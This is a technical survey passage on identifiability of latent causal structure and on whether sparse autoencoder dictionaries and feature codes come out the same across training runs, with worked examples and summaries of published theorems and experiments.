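An extra cause shared by barking and siamese creates a loop by adding a second path between the two features. In the example, it raises their correlation from 0.32 to 0.36, and the two smaller products are no longer equal. The test detects this with unlimited data, but with 1,000 passages the standard error of the correlation is about 0.03, nearly as large as the change. When barking and siamese each have both topics as parents, the violation is much larger, and all three products differ clearly.

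The test doesn't detect a second parent if only barking has one. Suppose barking is on in 95% of passages about both animals, 55% of those about dogs alone, 45% of those about cats alone and 5% of the rest. The two smaller products are exactly equal, so the four features look exactly like the leaves of a tree. But in that tree, the correlation between the hidden variables is 0.68 instead of the true 0.5, and labrador's correlation with its topic is 0.59 instead of 0.8.

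More features do not necessarily help. Suppose the researcher adds poodle, which depends only on dog and has a correlation of 0.8 with it. Recursive grouping now returns three hidden variables. One is connected to labrador and poodle, another to siamese and purring, and the third to barking and the other two hidden variables. The third variable does not exist in the process that generated the data, but this tree reproduces the joint distribution of all five features exactly. It also has 15 parameters, the same number as the true model with two topics and a second parent for barking, so a penalty on parameters would not favor either. A researcher who considers only trees could prove that no other tree fits and still have the wrong structure.

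A larger class of models would include the true structure, but uniqueness is then harder to prove. *Learning Discrete Latent Variable Structures with Tensor Rank Conditions* (2024) notes that identifiability is established for trees and for pyramid-shaped structures in which every latent variable has at least three observed children, but that more general structures remain difficult. Lee and Gu allow any graph among their on/off latent variables and let a feature have several latent parents. They prove that identifiability in this setting requires each latent variable to have at least three observed children. "Dog passage" and "cat passage" have only two each in the original quartet, so the four features that identify the tree among other trees are too few once other graphs are allowed.

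## Checking uniqueness when latent variables share indicators

In the five-feature example, barking responded to both topics. A researcher who considered only trees would have explained this with a hidden variable that does not exist. A measurement graph, the table of ones and zeros from the background section, can directly describe a feature that responds to more than one topic.

| Indicator | Dog passage | Cat passage |
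|---|---|---|
| labrador | 1 | 0 |
| poodle | 1 | 0 |
| siamese | 0 | 1 |
| purring | 0 | 1 |
| barking | 1 | 1 |

Most of the theorems below allow any DAG among the latent variables, but no arrows from one indicator to another or from an indicator to a latent variable.

### Pure children as anchors

Every feature in the table except barking is a pure child, meaning that it has exactly one latent parent. Suppose "dog passage" had a third pure child, leash. Once we know whether a passage is about dogs, no other latent variable affects labrador, poodle or leash. These three features therefore form a latent class model with two classes, however many other topics the corpus contains. The three-indicator calculation then gives the share of dog passages and the rates of the three features. The same calculation would work for cats if "cat passage" had three pure children.

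The pure children can also be used to calculate how often the topics occur together. Each topic covers half of the passages, and labrador and siamese are each on in 90% of passages about their own topic and 10% of the rest. The covariance of labrador and siamese is 0.08, so the covariance of the two topics is 0.08 / (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.125, and both topics occur together in 0.25 + 0.125 = 37.5% of passages. The joint frequencies of barking, labrador and siamese then determine how often barking is on in each of the four combinations of topics, which shows that it has a second parent.

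Pure children are common in psychology and education because, as *Identification of Nonlinear and Dependent Latent Factor Structure through Clique Search* (2026) notes, survey designers write questions that each measure a single construct. SAEs are not trained to produce pure children, so weaker conditions are of more interest here.

### Four conditions, from strict to loose

Lee and Gu (2025), in *Deep Discrete Encoders*, study models with several layers of binary latent variables, in which each variable depends on a weighted sum of its parents in the layer above. They summarize their condition as three pure children for each latent variable. The formal theorem needs only two, provided that any two different combinations of latent values give different weighted sums for at least one of the remaining indicators. A third pure child for each latent variable meets this requirement. With three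 latent variables, so does one shared indicator with weights 1, 2 and 4, because the eight combinations give eight different sums. A shared indicator with equal weights would not be enough by itself, because turning on only the first variable would give the same sum as turning on only the second. The proof works upward one layer at a time. Once the data determine the distribution of the lowest latent layer, that layer can be treated as observed data for the layer above.

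In their paper on binary latent causal models, Lee and Gu replace the pure children with a "double triangular" condition and drop the weighted sums. With K latent variables, K indicators form a triangular block if we can order them so that the first depends on one latent variable, and each later indicator depends on one new latent variable and possibly some of the previous latent variables. The condition requires two such blocks with no indicator in common. To identify the measurement graph as well as the number of latent variables, each latent variable must also have a child among the remaining indicators. Each block has to start with a pure child, although Lee and Gu present the condition as one without pure children. It therefore requires two pure children in total, instead of two for each latent variable, and both may belong to the same latent variable.

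The generic condition of Zhang and colleagues, from the background section, is even looser. It only requires that, within each block, every latent variable can be paired with a different indicator that depends on it. For example, suppose three indicators have parents (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1), three more have the same parents, and a seventh depends on all three latent variables. This graph has no pure children, so it cannot be double triangular, but it meets the generic condition.

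| Condition | Pure children needed | Fewest indicators for K latent variables | Subset condition | Exceptional parameter values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pure children each | 3K | 3K | automatic | none |
| Two pure children each, plus different sums | 2K | 2K + 1 | automatic | none |
| Double triangular | 2 | 2K + 1 | needs a separate check | none |
| Generic | 0 | 2K + 1 | needs a separate check | a set of measure zero |

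The last column matters in practice because a trained network's parameters may not be typical. Lee and Gu note that their generic theorem for deep discrete encoders cannot pinpoint the parameter values where uniqueness fails.

*Identification of Nonlinear and Dependent Latent Factor Structure through Clique Search* proves that if each latent variable has at least one pure child, only one latent structure matches the graph that connects indicators with a shared latent parent. The analyst must first obtain that graph from the data, which requires further assumptions.

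### Finding the blocks in an example

Lee and Gu illustrate their condition with three latent variables and eight indicators.

| Indicator | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₅ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X₆ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X₇ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X₈ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

H₃ has no pure child, so theorems that ask for pure children of every latent variable do not apply. A greedy search can find the two blocks:

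1. Look for a row with a single one. X₁ qualifies. Put it in the first block and delete its row and the column for H₁.
2. In what remains, X₂ has a single one, under H₂. Add it to the block and delete its row and that column.
3. Only H₃ is left, and X₃ depends on it. The first block is X₁, X₂, X₃.
4. Restore the columns and search the five unused rows. X₆ has a single one, under H₂. After deleting that column, X₇ has a single one, under H₃. X₅ then supplies H₁. The second block is X₆, X₇, X₅.
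5. Check the leftovers, X₄ and X₈. X₄ depends on all three latent variables, so no column is empty.

The search can fail on a graph that meets the condition. If the first block takes X₁, X₆ and X₃, it uses up both pure children, and no remaining row has a single 1. If the second block ends with X₄ instead of X₅, X₅ and X₈ are left, and neither depends on H₂. A failed search therefore doesn't show that the graph violates the condition until the analyst has tried the other choices.

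The subset condition remains to be checked. H₁ acts on X₁ to X₅, H₂ on X₂, X₄, X₆ and X₇, and H₃ on X₃, X₄, X₅ and X₇. None of these sets contains another, so the example passes.

Without X₈, which depends on no latent variable, the example has seven indicators for eight latent combinations. For eight classes, the previous section's table gave seven indicators for generic identifiability and 15 for a guarantee in every case. Lee and Gu can guarantee identifiability with seven because they assume more about the rates. They require an indicator to have a different distribution for every combination of its parents' values, so an on/off feature with two parents needs four different rates. A feature that comes on equally often whenever at least one parent is on would violate this assumption.

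Without this assumption, the same data can fit two different measurement graphs. Suppose an indicator is on in 90% of passages when exactly one of H₁ and H₂ is on, and in 10% otherwise. The indicator could be a child of both H₁ and H₂, or a pure child of a new latent variable that is on when exactly one of them is on.

### From the observed distribution to the graph

The proof has four steps, and each uses a different part of the conditions.

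**Full-rank tables.** For a triangular block with K on/off indicators, the probabilities of each indicator pattern given each latent combination form a table with 2^K rows and 2^K columns. Lee and Gu prove that the determinant of this table is never zero. In their simulated version of the example, X₁ is on at a rate of 0.1 when H₁ is off and 0.9 when H₁ is on. Switching H₂ on raises the rate of X₂ by 0.35 if H₁ is off and by 0.25 if H₁ is on. The determinant for these two indicators is 0.8² × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.056. It could be zero only if one of these differences were zero, which the assumption about rates forbids.

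This already gives a lower limit on the number of latent variables, because the joint table of the two blocks has rank 2³ = 8 and two binary latent variables can produce a rank of at most 4. The argument requires the latent variables to be binary. If they take three values, the determinant can be zero even when all the distributions differ.

The two blocks each have Kruskal rank 8 and the leftover indicators have at least 2, so the ranks sum to at least 18, the minimum Kruskal's theorem requires for eight classes. The data therefore determine the size of each class and every indicator's rate in it, but not which class corresponds to which combination of H₁, H₂ and H₃.

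To recover the measurement graph, we can first use the second block to sort the eight classes. X₆ has one latent parent, so it has two rates across the classes and divides them into two groups of four. X₇ splits each group into pairs, and X₅ separates the two classes in each pair, which differ only in H₁. We can then find the parents of X₂ by counting its rates. Its rate differs within the pairs, so H₁ is a parent. H₁ and H₃ both vary within each group of four, but X₂ has only two rates there, so H₃ is not a parent. X₂ has four rates across all eight classes, so H₂ is its second parent. The same counting identifies the parents of every indicator.

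**The latent distribution.** We still need to determine which four classes have H₁ on. We link two classes whenever some indicator of H₁ has the same rate in both. Switching H₂ or H₃ does not change the rate of X₁, so classes that differ only in these variables are linked. Switching H₁ changes the rates of all its indicators, so no link joins a class with H₁ on to one with H₁ off. The classes therefore fall into two groups, though which group to label "on" remains undetermined. Repeating this procedure for H₂ and H₃ gives the joint distribution of the latent variables, which, under faithfulness, determines their DAG up to Markov equivalence.

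This last step requires the subset condition, because if H₂ acted on every indicator of H₁, switching H₂ would change all of them and the links would be missing.

### Conditions that uniqueness requires

A double triangular structure is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Lee and Gu also prove two necessary conditions for their class of models, and a graph that violates either one is not uniquely identifiable.

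One condition is the rule from the previous section that each latent variable must act on at least three indicators, which has been proved for categorical indicators. If a latent variable acts on only two, then with the other latent variables held fixed, the analyst has two indicators of one hidden class, and many combinations of class sizes and rates fit. In the quartet, these alternative solutions may need an extra arrow, such as one from "cat passage" to labrador, which a tree does not allow.

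The subset condition is necessary even if the analyst knows the measurement graph. In Lee and Gu's counterexample, H₁ acts on all six indicators and H₂ on three of them. The two latent variables are independent, and each is on with probability 0.4.

| | Both off | Only H₂ on | Only H₁ on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Rival model | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

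Suppose H₁ stands for "about dogs" and H₂ for "formal". The rival replaces H₂ with a variable that means "formal" outside dog passages and "informal" within them. If an indicator of both variables has rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in the original model, in the order of the table, its rates in the rival are 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6. The three indicators of H₁ alone do not change. Both models give the same observed distribution and have the same measurement graph. But in the rival, H₂ is on in 40% of the passages that are not about dogs and in 60% of those that are, so its latent graph needs an arrow between H₁ and H₂, which the original does not have.

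Few people would choose the rival's H₂ as a concept. We can exclude it by assuming that switching on any parent always raises an indicator's rate, which rules out the drop from 0.9 to 0.6. With this assumption, Lee and Gu no longer need the subset condition. Zhang and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is not enough. They require only that an indicator respond most strongly when all its parents are on, and they construct a counterexample with four latent variables and 12 indicators that meets this requirement but violates the subset condition. Identifiability fails on a set of parameter values with positive volume, so generic identifiability fails too. They can drop the subset condition only if each latent variable adds a fixed amount to an indicator's score, regardless of the values of the other latent variables. Exchanging meanings would make the effect of H₂ positive in some passages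 and negative in others, which a fixed amount cannot reproduce.

Meeting both necessary conditions does not guarantee uniqueness. Lee and Gu give an example with three latent variables and four on/off indicators. Three of the indicators each have a different pair of latent variables as parents, and the fourth has all three latent variables as parents. Every latent variable therefore has three indicators, and no latent variable's set of indicators contains another's. But the model has 27 free parameters (7 for the latent distribution and 20 for the rates), while the joint distribution of the indicators has only 15 free probabilities, too few to determine the parameters uniquely.

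All of these theorems also assume that every combination of latent values can occur. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2021), in *Learning latent causal graphs via mixture oracles*, show what can happen otherwise with an example that fits dogs and labradors well. Suppose half of the passages are about dogs and half of those are about labradors. One continuous indicator responds to dogs and another to labradors. Three models give exactly the same distribution:

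- An on/off variable for dogs has an arrow to an on/off variable for labradors, and each has its own indicator.
- Two independent on/off variables have no arrow between them. The first stands for dogs. The second matters only in dog passages, where it decides whether the labrador indicator responds, so that indicator has two parents.
- A single variable has three values: no dog, another dog, labrador.

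Only the model with a single variable satisfies all the assumptions of Kivva and colleagues' theorem. An analyst who applied the theorem correctly would therefore get that model as the unique answer and lose the arrow from dog to labrador.

### Counting the components of a mixture

The main theorem of Kivva and colleagues allows latent variables with any finite number of values and doesn't require pure children. It identifies how many latent variables there are and how many values each has. But it assumes access to a "mixture oracle", a procedure that takes any set of indicators and returns the number of distinct components in their joint distribution, along with each component's weight and distribution.

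If different combinations of parent values always produce different distributions, the number of components for a set of indicators is the product of the numbers of values of all their latent parents. In the dog and cat example, if each feature keeps its strength instead of being reduced to on or off, labrador has two components because it has one binary parent, and barking has four because it has two. Labrador and barking together also have four. Adding the base-2 logarithms for the separate features and subtracting the logarithm for the pair gives 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the two features share one binary parent. For labrador and siamese, the result is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so they share none. Similar sums over larger sets recover the whole measurement graph, provided that no two latent variables act on exactly the same indicators. If they did, we could merge them into one variable with more values.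 The theorem also requires the subset condition to recover the latent distribution, and by convention a variable that could be split in two counts as two.

The oracle is a strong assumption. In one example, it is enough to identify everything even though three latent variables have only three indicators, each with two parents. For categorical data, this structure would violate Lee and Gu's necessary condition for identifiability, because each latent variable has only two indicators.

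An oracle exists when the mixture itself is identifiable, for example if its components are Gaussian or well separated, but not for on/off indicators in general. A feature that is on in half of the passages gives only the number 0.5, which is compatible with one, two or four components. Lee and Gu show that looking at three indicators together does not solve the problem. If H₁ acts on H₂, X₁ and X₂, while H₂ acts on X₃, the oracle should return four components. But the three indicators are independent given H₁ alone, so two components reproduce their distribution. The theorem therefore cannot be used for SAE features that have been reduced to on or off.

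Even with continuous indicators, the results depend on how much the components overlap. Kivva and colleagues approximated the oracle with a clustering method in 600 simulations with Gaussian components of small variance. The recovered graphs averaged between 0 and 1.33 errors, depending on problem size, and the true graphs had 3 to 25 edges. When Lee and Gu ran this method on the eight-indicator example with Gaussian indicators, it got 11.4 of the 24 possible edges wrong with 1,000 samples and 10.8 with 10,000, barely better than guessing. It often found two components where there were as many as eight. Lee and Gu's own method made 1.7 and 1.4 errors, but it was given the information that every latent variable was binary.

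### How much data the conditions need

Lee and Gu also tested what happens when a graph violates their conditions. They simulated the eight-indicator example with the latent variables in a chain, H₁ → H₂ → H₃, and altered the column for H₃ in two ways. In one version, the indicators of H₃ overlapped so heavily with those of H₂ that the subset condition failed. In the other, H₃ had only two indicators. The table shows the average number of wrong edges over 300 trials.

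| Version | Measurement graph: 1,000 samples | 5,000 | 10,000 | Latent graph: 1,000 samples | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions met | 1.90 | 1.64 | 1.48 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Subset condition violated | 4.62 | 3.58 | 3.01 | 1.46 | 1.66 |
| Too few indicators for H₃ | 3.95 | 4.04 | 4.00 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The maximum is 24 for the measurement graph and 3 for the latent graph. With only two indicators for H₃, ten times as much data made almost no difference, as the theory predicts. In the version that violates the subset condition, the measurement graph improved with more data, contrary to the paper's text, while the latent graph got slightly worse. This is consistent with the counterexample above, in which the two models have the same measurement graph and differ only in their latent variables.

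These conditions favor the method, because it was given the true number of latent variables and each fit started from a mixture of 70% true parameter values and 30% noise. The simulations therefore show that the data contain enough information to keep a fit near the right answer, but not that a search from a random start would find it.

Even so, with 10,000 samples, the method's estimate of the graph that meets the conditions had 1.48 wrong edges on average. The edge from H₃ to X₄ was wrong in 41% of the trials. Switching H₃ changes the rate of X₄ by only 0.13 to 0.14, and the method counts an edge only if the typical estimated change exceeds 0.125. The theorem requires only that the change be nonzero. In a larger preliminary test with eight latent variables and 24 indicators, the method got 92% of the 192 entries right, or all but about 15.

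### Checking a fitted graph

Because the true measurement graph is unknown, an analyst has to check the conditions on the fitted one. Whether that check is valid depends on which alternative graphs the theorem rules out. Some results cover only models that meet the conditions. A fitted graph that meets them would then be unique among graphs that also do, but a graph that violates them might fit just as well.

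Lee and Gu point out that their theorem is stronger because it places the double triangular and subset conditions on only one model, while the other models can be any in the class with the same number of latent variables. The class still requires binary latent variables, no arrows between indicators, faithfulness, positive probability for every latent combination, and different distributions for different combinations of parents. The argument does not require the model that meets the conditions to have generated the data. So if a fitted model belongs to this class, reproduces the observed distribution exactly and has a graph that meets both conditions, it seems to be unique among models in the class with the same number of latent variables, apart from the harmless changes. This is an inference from Lee and Gu's remarks, and they do not state it as a theorem.

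The theorem of Zhang and colleagues also allows rivals that violate its graphical condition. But it excludes a set of measure zero, and the analyst would need more than the graph to show that the fitted rates lie outside that set.

The necessary conditions are best checked first because they are easy to check and a failure is conclusive. If a latent variable has fewer than three categorical indicators, or if one latent variable's indicators contain another's, a rival exists in Lee and Gu's class, and only further assumptions could exclude it. If the model passes both checks, the next step is to look for the two triangular blocks. Finding them supports uniqueness in the sense just described. If an exhaustive search finds no blocks, uniqueness remains undecided, and the generic condition is worth trying.

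However, no fitted model reproduces the distribution exactly, and a single wrong edge can change the result of the check. Lee and Gu fitted their model to students' answers to 17 questions on subtracting fractions. A penalized likelihood score favored three latent skills over two or four, and they interpret the skills as finding a common denominator, writing an integer as a fraction, and subtracting integers. The second skill has only one pure child, question 4, but the graph is double triangular. It also satisfies the subset condition, but only because of question 4, since the other seven questions that need the second skill also need the third. If question 4 needed the third skill too, the condition would fail and the arrows between the skills would no longer be unique. An earlier analysis of the same data produced a graph that differs in four of the 51 question-skill entries but agrees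 about question 4, which is somewhat reassuring. An analyst could test this more directly by refitting the model to resampled data and reporting how often the graph passes the check.

The other limitation concerns the number of latent variables, and more data would not remove it. Lee and Gu's theorem rules out models with fewer latent variables than the one that meets the condition, but it rules out models with more only if they are also double triangular. In the five-feature example, the true graph has two topics and passes every check, because labrador and siamese form one block, poodle and purring form the other, and barking depends on both topics. But the tree with three hidden variables from the previous section gives exactly the same distribution. The theorem does not rule out this tree, even though it belongs to Lee and Gu's class, because it has more latent variables and is not double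 triangular. Fitting three latent variables would at least produce a warning, since none of them has three indicators of its own. A researcher who fitted two would see every check pass and would need a separate reason to prefer two latent variables to three.

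## Checking that the sparse dictionary comes out the same each time

The theorems in the last two sections apply to one dictionary at a time. They leave open whether the activations determine that dictionary, and whether the dictionary determines which features are active on an input. Researchers in signal processing studied both questions long before SAEs existed. They call finding the active features sparse coding if they already know the dictionary, and dictionary learning if they have to find the dictionary too.

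### One activation with two sparse codes

Consider four directions of length 1 in a plane:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.8, 0.6), d₄ = (0.6, 0.8).

The activation (2, 2.2) equals both 2d₁ + 2.2d₂ and d₃ + 2d₄. Each code uses two directions with positive strengths, and the codes have no direction in common. As on/off features, the first code is 1, 1, 0, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1, 1, so a researcher can get opposite data from the same activation and the same dictionary.

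One measure of this risk is mutual coherence, μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different directions in the dictionary. Here it is 0.96, for d₃ and d₄. To see why it matters, suppose two codes with at most k active features each rebuild the same activation. Their difference w has at most 2k nonzero entries, and Dw = 0. The table of cosines among those 2k directions has ones on the diagonal and entries no larger than μ elsewhere. If (2k − 1)μ < 1, each diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row, which makes the table invertible and forces w to be zero. A code with k active features is therefore unique if

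k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2.

With μ = 0.96, this guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1. The guarantee is weak for any large dictionary, because many directions in few dimensions must overlap. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) restates the Welch bound, a lower limit on this overlap. For 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, the bound implies that μ is at least 0.0325. Even a dictionary that met this bound would have guaranteed uniqueness only up to 15 active features, and SAEs often use 40 or more. Actual dictionaries overlap more, since Miller and colleagues found that SAE directions become nearly orthogonal only when the training objective penalizes overlap.

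The restricted isometry property is a finer test. It holds at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every vector z with a given number of nonzero entries. In other words, the dictionary roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. To make codes with k active features unique, the property must hold for 2k nonzero entries with δ below 1, because the difference between two codes can have that many. In the plane, the difference between the two codes above is (2, 2.2, −1, −2), which the dictionary maps to zero, so the property fails.

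A value of δ just below 1 is also a problem, because a small error in the activation can then cause a large change in the code. For example, the vector d₃ − d₄ has a squared length of only 0.08, although its code (1, −1) has a squared length of 2. Nobody can check the property directly for a realistic dictionary, because 4,096 directions have more than 10¹⁶⁹ subsets of 80.

### When the activations determine the dictionary

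Learning the dictionary as well as the codes allows more possible solutions. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) proved uniqueness for random sparse codes and a square dictionary, which has as many directions as dimensions. SAEs usually have several times as many directions as dimensions, so this result does not cover them.

A 2015 theorem by Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer does allow extra directions. Song, Muhamed and colleagues adapt it to SAEs in *Position* (2025). The theorem assumes the spark condition, under which no two different codes with at most k active features rebuild the same activation. If two dictionaries satisfy this condition and exactly rebuild every activation in a suitable set, using at most k active features for each, then they are the same except for the order and scaling of their directions.

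The theorem guarantees that a set of k·C(K, k)² activations can be enough, where K is the size of the dictionary and C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from it. This comes to 940,800 activations for K = 16 and k = 3, and to more than 10¹⁹⁴ for K = 4,096 and k = 40. Fewer can be enough in practice. In the small case, Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 50,000 samples and obtained an average similarity of 0.97 to the true dictionary. The spark condition is mild, because any 80 typical directions in 768 dimensions are linearly independent. Exact reconstruction is harder to satisfy, because SAEs always leave some error on real activations.

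*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) extends identifiability to cases where the number of features is unknown, assuming that each input contains few features and that their directions are nearly orthogonal. It identifies the smallest set of features that accounts for the data.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask whether the best SAE recovers the true features. They assume that these features are active independently and equally often, and that the SAE uses the same matrix to encode and decode. The best SAE then recovers the features exactly if they are so rare that almost no input contains two, and if no two true directions form an acute angle. The solution is unique if the SAE has exactly as many features as the network. But a 768-dimensional space can hold at most 1,536 directions with no acute angles between them, so the angle condition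 rules out most of the superposition that SAEs are meant to resolve.

When several features are active, even the best SAE can get their strengths wrong. In one example from Cui and colleagues, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which was the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third is lost.

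Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, drop the restriction on angles. They approximate the training loss by considering only inputs with a single active feature. Their bound on the approximation error assumes that the average input has at most one active feature. When the average is exactly one, the bound is as large as the worst squared error on any input, so it is informative only for much sparser data. Under the approximation, an SAE has zero loss if it correctly reconstructs each true direction when that direction appears alone. If the SAE has more features than the network, it can do this in many ways, some of which recover no true feature. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, summarizes the same theory as showing that only recovering the true features minimizes the loss,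 which is hard to reconcile with this result.

Tang and colleagues propose to reduce the ambiguity by "anchoring" some SAE features to directions the researcher already knows, such as the average activation for a labeled class of images. On synthetic data with 1,000 true features, anchoring raised the share that a TopK SAE recovered from 84.9% to 87.6%, excluding the anchors themselves. A researcher who uses anchors should say so in any claim of uniqueness, because the labels then help determine which features the SAE learns.

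### A stable dictionary can still leave the codes open

Nelson and colleagues study statistical identifiability, meaning agreement between independently trained SAEs, rather than structural identifiability, which concerns the true features. Their first theorem shows that every training run could learn the same dictionary perfectly and still produce a different on/off table. They construct a dictionary that contains four directions arranged like d₁ to d₄. For any continuous encoder that uses at most k features, another such encoder gives exactly the same reconstructions but activates different features on some inputs. The theorem proves only that such dictionaries exist, so whether SAEs learn anything like them has to be measured.

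To rule the problem out, Nelson and colleagues relax the restricted isometry property so that it depends only on which features are active together in the data. For two independent inputs, the dictionary must roughly preserve the length of every code that uses only features active on at least one of them. This condition can be measured, but it is tied to one distribution of inputs. That limitation may matter in practice. Dorrell derived conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy and found that real SAEs met them on their training data but failed them increasingly on more distant datasets.

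The measurement adds up the squared cosines between each direction in a set and all the others, then averages these sums over the set. It is 0.92 for d₃ and d₄ alone and 0 for orthogonal directions. Nelson and colleagues use the 2k features with the highest scores on a single input, instead of going through all pairs of inputs, because these features are the most likely to interfere with one another.

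Their main theorem says that two SAEs nearly agree on both the dictionary and the codes, up to order and sign, under the following conditions:

- The approximate isometry property holds for both SAEs with δ below 1.
- The supports are rich enough. For every feature, there are two observed supports that have only that feature in common, and any two features also occur in separate supports that do not overlap.
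- The strengths are diverse. On each support, the codes spread over a region with positive volume instead of lying on a thinner surface.
- The activations are bounded, and the reconstruction error is below a small limit on every input.

The proof is geometric. Each support spans a k-dimensional subspace. The activations vary in every direction within that subspace, so a second SAE with small error must have a subspace in almost the same position. Two subspaces that share only the feature "dog" intersect along the dog direction, so the matching subspaces in the second SAE must also intersect along nearly that direction. Once all the features are matched this way, the isometry property forces the codes to agree as well. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

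While checking the proof with the proof assistant Lean, Nelson and colleagues found that their original diversity assumption was too weak, and replaced it. The Lean proof covers the geometric argument but does not derive that argument's premises from the new assumption about the distribution.

The richness condition excludes the dictionary from the opening example with features p ("dog") and r ("extra movement for a labrador"). Every support that contains r also contains p, so no two supports can have only r in common. The less natural dictionary, with features p and q = p + r, satisfies the condition because its features are never active together, but it loses the hierarchy.

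The limit on error is also very strict. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the overlap measure is about 0.10, but the squared length of a rebuilt vector can range from about 0.46 to 1.75 times that of its code, so δ is about 0.75. With this δ and 40 active features, the theorem allows an error of about 0.001 times a diversity constant that cannot exceed the length of a code. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on a language model had squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18 for activations of length 1, or typical errors of about 0.4. The theorem explains what helps two runs agree, but its guarantee does not cover SAEs with errors this large.

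### Agreement on synthetic and real activations

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to the TopK SAE. AbsTopK allows negative strengths and keeps the 40 largest in absolute value. The "identifiable SAE" (iSAE) adds a penalty on the overlap measure. The third replaces the one-pass encoder with five refinement steps. All activations had 768 dimensions, and all SAEs had 4,096 features, 40 of them active.

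They matched the features of two runs and measured dictionary similarity as the average absolute cosine between matched pairs. They measured code similarity as the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. For example, if each run has 40 active features and 23 are shared, the overlap is 23/57, or 0.40.

| SAE | Synthetic data: dictionary | Synthetic data: codes | Pythia-160M: dictionary | Pythia-160M: codes | Pythia-160M: squared error |
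|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| iSAE, five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

The synthetic data came from random directions with both positive and negative strengths. An ordinary TopK SAE needs a second, opposite feature to represent negative strengths, so much of its poor result there comes from this mismatch with the data. With AbsTopK, the dictionary was already nearly stable, and the better encoder then made the codes consistent.

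On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, the most expressive encoder had the lowest error but also the lowest agreement. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle for this encoder is optimization, because it could represent a better solution but training does not find the same one each time. Its results were similar on the vision model DINOv2, where its code overlap was 0.356, compared with 0.519 for TopK and 0.585 for the iSAE, which had the highest overlap.

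On Pythia, the overlap penalty raised code overlap from 0.398 to 0.472 when the researchers computed the codes from the learned dictionaries with a standard sparse-coding algorithm, but lowered it from 0.631 to 0.526 when they used the SAEs' own encoders. Code agreement therefore depends on both the dictionary and the encoder. It also has little to do with some popular benchmarks, as all four variants scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on a test of how well individual features detect known concepts.

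### Why studies of random seeds reach different verdicts

Published estimates of SAE stability range from low to high. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, conclude that an SAE provides a useful decomposition rather than a universal list of features. Song and colleagues argue that high consistency is attainable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs and found a large group of stable features and a smaller group of unstable ones.

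| Study | SAE | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 features | Cosine of at least 0.7 with the same partner in both encoder and decoder | 42% of features |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 features | The same | 30% of features |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 features | Average cosine between matched decoder directions | 0.80 |
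| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features | Similar decoder direction in at least 95% of other runs | 52% of features |
| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 4,096 features | Average cosine, then overlap of active features | 0.81, then 0.40 |

Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures. Poor matches still add to an average. For example, if 60% of the pairs have a cosine of 0.98 and the rest 0.45, the average is 0.77, but only 60% pass a threshold of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also require agreement in the encoder, which the other thresholds and averages don't include. Song and colleagues and Nelson and colleagues report almost the same TopK results where they measure the same thing. The much lower figure of 0.40 from Nelson and colleagues is for the codes.

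The SAEs differ too. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the dictionary grows or more features become active, and rises with longer training. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest agreement, so their 0.80 is an attainable level more than a typical one. They also found that, within a dictionary, the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. A graph built from frequent features should therefore be more reproducible than the overall average suggests.

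Stability also depends on the activation function. In the GPT-2 experiments, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable in a ReLU SAE that penalizes total activation strength, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with a similar number of active features. But the ReLU SAE explained only 83% of the variance, while the TopK SAE explained 89%. More training did not eliminate unstable features in the TopK SAE, where the share that reappeared in at most 5% of runs leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

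The unstable features rarely reappear individually, but in every run they span roughly the same lower-dimensional region, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 synthetic features in general positions and 20 confined to a plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As with d₁ to d₄, there were many ways to describe activity in the plane. For such features, a researcher may be able to claim that the region is stable, but not the particular directions in it. On GPT-2, removing unstable features harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

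### Tests against random baselines

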